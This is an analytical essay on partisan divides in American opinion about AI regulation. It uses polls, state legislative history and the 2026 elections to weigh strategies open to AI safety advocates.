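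Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country, with 54% trusting it to regulate AI effectively, compared with a third of Republicans. Most of this probably reflects who was president, and the American figures could reverse if a Democrat won in 2028.

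Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of some AI companies have diverged quickly. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also scored higher among Republicans. Anthropic, new to the ranking, had a gap of only 1 point, although the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A public dispute with a president evidently doesn't always divide opinion of a company along party lines, perhaps because few people follow such disputes.

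These results are compatible. A Democrat and a Republican can both fear AI and want strict rules, even if the Democrat doubts that Trump's government will write good ones and dislikes OpenAI for being close to him, while the Republican trusts the government and likes the company. An advocate who says that AI is "still bipartisan" may be right about support for rules but wrong about attitudes toward the government and AI companies.

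Naming politicians may widen the partisan gap on AI regulation. The Annenberg survey also included a question on whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, but it was far wider than the 24-point gap on the question that named no politician. The two questions measured different things, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the names.

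### Quotations without names

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and children, had already opposed preemption (a federal law that stops states from making their own AI rules) when it surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes two tests relevant to party cues.

In the first, voters read statements about AI by five public figures without learning who had made them.

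| Hidden speaker | What the statement argued | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time | The US must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
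| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Andreessen's statement divided people almost evenly, with 31% disagreeing, while only 18% disagreed with Altman's. Because respondents didn't know who the speakers were, they were judging only the messages. Advocates can learn from this that a call for moral care appeals to more people than a claim that AI will save the world. But Toscano and Stone didn't show other voters the same statements with the names attached, so we don't know how much support Hawley's name would win among Republicans or lose among Democrats. Agreeing that engineers should be moral is also easy, and none of the five statements included a warning that AI could kill everyone.

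The second test was a randomised experiment about candidates. Each person heard that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district had taken one of three positions, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The positions were making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, and speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Toscano and Stone scored each position as the share of people more likely to vote for the candidate minus the share less likely to.

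Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, including with their own party's voters. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates with voters from both parties in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but in Democratic states Republican voters preferred Republicans who supported it. A likely reason is that preemption would stop a Democratic legislature from regulating AI in California, but would take power away from Republicans' own side in Utah.

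Because assignment was random, the average differences between positions are probably real. The state-by-state results are less reliable. Three positions, two candidках' parties, two kinds of voter and three kinds of state make 36 groups. If these were equal in size, each would have about 170 people, and its score could be wrong by up to about 15 points. The red-state groups were larger because the institute surveyed extra people in five Republican states. Toscano and Stone also acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and a voter who is "less likely" to support a Republican may still never vote for a Democrat.

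The survey did ask about one danger close to loss of control. If an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 69% of voters wanted major penalties for the company, about as many as if it had persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%). Support tended to be higher in the Republican states than in the country as a whole.

### Where legislators divide

State legislators showed a similar mix of agreement and division before ChatGPT. In a survey by Jacobson and colleagues in late 2021 and early 2022, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred something looser.

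The bills that Jacobson and colleagues studied show how one word can revive an existing dispute. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, but some legislators denied that there was a problem. The supporters then talked about transparency instead, and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

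In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill about AI and discrimination in insurance passed on a party-line vote after insurers and civil rights groups took opposing sides. The next year, six academics testified for a stricter bill on facial recognition that covered schools as well as the police, and Republicans were divided over it.

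This is somewhat encouraging for people who warn about extinction. The argument that "nobody can see inside these systems" is close to the one that worked in Idaho, and it describes a new problem that is not associated with either party. Among the nearer-term harms, racial bias seems the most likely to divide legislators. Autonomous weapons may also divide them, although Social Change Lab found the subject powerful in Britain. In the American survey, 65% of Democratic legislators and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of military use outweighed the benefits.

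Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was never very deep. Republicans could accept a weak law because it implicitly approved the use of AI, and Democrats could accept it as a first step towards a stronger one. The parties would have found out how much they disagreed when somebody proposed the stronger law.

Disagreement over AI's effect on jobs could divide voters in a similar way. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians who they expected to gain and lose from AI. Dolan (2026) explains in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that they sorted people into four groups by their answers. People who thought AI would replace workers and hurt consumers tended to want laws to delay or prevent job losses. Optimists preferred retraining and help for workers who had to change industries. These beliefs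 already matched people's party preferences to some extent, so a politician could win votes by appealing to one group against another. The survey measured opinion at only one point in time, and someone who loses a job to AI may change groups very quickly.

### Whether Republicans followed Trump

On 14 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". If Republicans take their opinions on AI from him, they should have become less worried.

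Several polls from around that time report results by party. In late spring, YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI. The figures in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) come from the week after Trump's remark. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, took a few days later.

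| Dates in 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| 18 to 21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| 24 to 28 September | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Ortutay and Sanders |

The questions in the first and last rows are almost the same. Democrats answered similarly both times, but the Republican figure was about 16 points lower in September. We might expect a difference in polling methods alone to affect both parties, so a real change among Republicans is plausible. However, the two pollsters recruit people in different ways, and almost four months of news separated their polls. To isolate the effect of Trump's remark, one pollster would have to ask Republicans the same question shortly before and after it.

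Much of the division also predates the remark. In YouGov figures that were online by mid-September, conservatives were 3 points more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity in 2023, but 17 points less worried in 2026, a swing of 20 points. On climate change, Democrats and Republicans took a decade to move 34 points apart.

Support for regulation doesn't seem to have collapsed. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a poll taken between 16 and 20 September, 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, compared with 61% in March. If Republicans are about 35% of likely voters, a 16-point fall in their support would lower the total by 5 or 6 points, unless support rose a lot among other voters. Republicans may have grown less worried about the speed of AI without turning against rules for it.

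Fear of China may matter as much as loyalty to Trump. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to stay ahead. A Republican who gives that answer may believe the warning completely and fear a Chinese superintelligence more than an American one. Repeating the warning to that person wouldn't help, but a plan for a treaty binding China might.

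The wording of the choice also affects how people answer. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful AI development over rapid advancement aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. "Careful" sounds like less of a sacrifice than "slow down and potentially fall behind".

Trump softened his position in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. All the polls in the table came earlier, so they can't show whether Republicans followed him back. His supporters also had little time to take in the new position before he told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A loyal Republican could therefore find support for either view in what he said that month.

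### Bernie Sanders and the ban

Republicans could also have been reacting against the left. Bernie Sanders, one of the country's most famous left-wing politicians, was the Senate sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, which came out in the same month as Trump's "hoax" remark. Nicholson's experiments suggest that a well-known opponent's support can make a policy less popular. A poll from late September can't show which Republicans were following Trump and which were reacting against Sanders.

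Common Dreams reported 68% support for the bill, which is some evidence against a strong reaction. If Republicans made up 40% of the voters, support from everyone else would account for at most 60%, so at least one Republican in five must have supported the bill too. The true share was probably higher, since some Democrats and independents must have opposed it.

Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both take a tough line on AI. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) writes of the "strange bedfellows" that the backlash against AI has created. Bannon signed the October 2025 letter against superintelligence. Republicans who hear that both men distrust the AI companies get a cue from the left and the right.

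In September, voters hadn't settled which party to trust on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll published the day after Trump's remark put Republicans ahead 42% to 40%, within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen reported a significant advantage for Democrats. The two pollsters use different methods, so the change can't be confidently attributed to Trump's remark. Ortutay and Sanders found that about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, and that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue.

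### Whether advocates drove the right away

Some people who fear AI blame advocates on their own side for the partisan division. They say these advocates worked mainly with Democrats, took money from liberal donors and let Republicans conclude that AI safety was a left-wing cause. Others reply that any issue becomes partisan once it is prominent enough, whatever advocates do.

The first view has some support. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, so advocates had an audience to lose, and David Sacks used the donors in his attacks on the "doomers". But Republicans also warmed to OpenAI compared with Democrats, and safety advocates are unlikely to have caused that. Trump's enthusiasm for the industry would explain both changes. There is no way to test whether the result would have been different if advocates had spent their time on Republicans in 2023 instead.

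Advocates also kept some support on the right. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, and populist Republicans increasingly opposed their party's allies in Silicon Valley. By January 2026, according to Toscano and Stone, Republican leaders had failed twice to attach preemption of state AI laws to must-pass bills.

Prominence doesn't explain very well why some AI issues become partisan. Colorado's insurance bill split the parties in 2021, when few voters had given AI much thought. Data centres were far more prominent in 2026, yet *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states. One party could hardly have won all of those unless nearly all the places leaned its way. But ballot measures carry no party labels, and people who voted together against a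 data centre may have voted for different candidates on the same day. Partisanship seems to depend on whether leaders take opposite sides, which prominence makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

### Keeping quiet

Some advocates would respond by keeping AI safety out of the news and working with officials from both parties. The early state laws are the best evidence for this approach. In Idaho, the approach produced a unanimous vote, but the law only required companies to open their software to inspection, and the bail industry, which had a business interest in the law, helped write it. A quiet campaign for a halt to superintelligence would have no such ally and would face much richer opponents.

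The AI industry can also benefit when AI policy gets little public attention. Preemption had the least support of any proposal in the AI Policy Institute's poll, so its backers had good reason to attach it to a bill about something else, which is harder to do when the public is paying attention.

Advocates can no longer keep AI a low-profile issue. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters in November said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. People overstate such things when a pollster prompts them, but 56% is far above the 6% who put AI among their top two issues in early summer. A disaster could make AI matter even more to voters. Discussing the earlier poll, The Argument compared AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

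### Conservative and religious messengers

Another proposal is to recruit speakers whom Republicans already trust. The quotations from Pope Leo and Hawley, presented without their names, show that religious and populist arguments can appeal to many voters. The experiment on candidates suggests that Republicans who want to hold AI companies liable don't lose support among Republican voters. This is some of the best evidence that conservative politicians can act on AI without losing their voters' support.

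This is weaker evidence about warnings of extinction, because Hawley's statement was about workers and elites and the popular policy concerned children. A Republican who warned that AI could kill everyone would be contradicting a remark by Trump, which is politically riskier than asking for safer chatbots. Tappin and colleagues' results suggest that the argument would still have some effect on voters, but the politician might lose a primary election before seeing that effect.

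Conservative messengers may also change the message. In December, the news site Transformer published articles on the next presidential election by members of Congress from each party. Trahan (2026), a Democrat, wrote *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. An advocate who wants safety tests could work with both of them, but one who thinks the race itself will kill people would have trouble with Moran's title. Trahan's title makes AI rules sound like something only Democrats will deliver.

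### Choosing a party

The remaining proposal is to accept that AI will be a partisan issue and back the party more likely to act. Its supporters argue that parties, rather than coalitions of sympathetic individuals, pass major laws.

The morning after the November elections, Hashim (2026) reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. He judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, but he didn't think AI had decided people's votes outside some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributed the victories at least partly to Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

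Campaign groups that wanted stricter rules seemed to do very well. Gage counts $44.4 million in spending by safety and populist groups, against $27.9 million by groups that wanted lighter regulation, whose funders included OpenAI's president and the founders of the venture capital firm a16z. Two of the groups that wanted stricter rules, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost.

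Campaign groups choose opponents they think they can beat, so the defeat of all 11 is less impressive than it sounds. If each had a 90% chance of losing without the groups' involvement, all 11 would lose about 31% of the time. At 80%, that falls to about 9%. The results make it harder to argue that politicians lose their seats for opposing the AI industry, but they don't show whether the groups' messages changed votes or, if so, which messages did.

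A party can also win on an issue without agreeing on what to do about it. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the Democrats, who won with many kinds of candidate and little consensus, to divide under pressure to deliver results. Trahan wants them to act before 2028, but a Democrat elected to block data centres may have no view on testing the most powerful models.

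Even if Democrats were united, advocates who have given up on persuading Republicans would still need Republican votes to pass a strong law before Trump's term ends in January 2029. On Hashim's election-night figures, Democrats would have 56 senators and need 4 Republicans to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to overcome. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.
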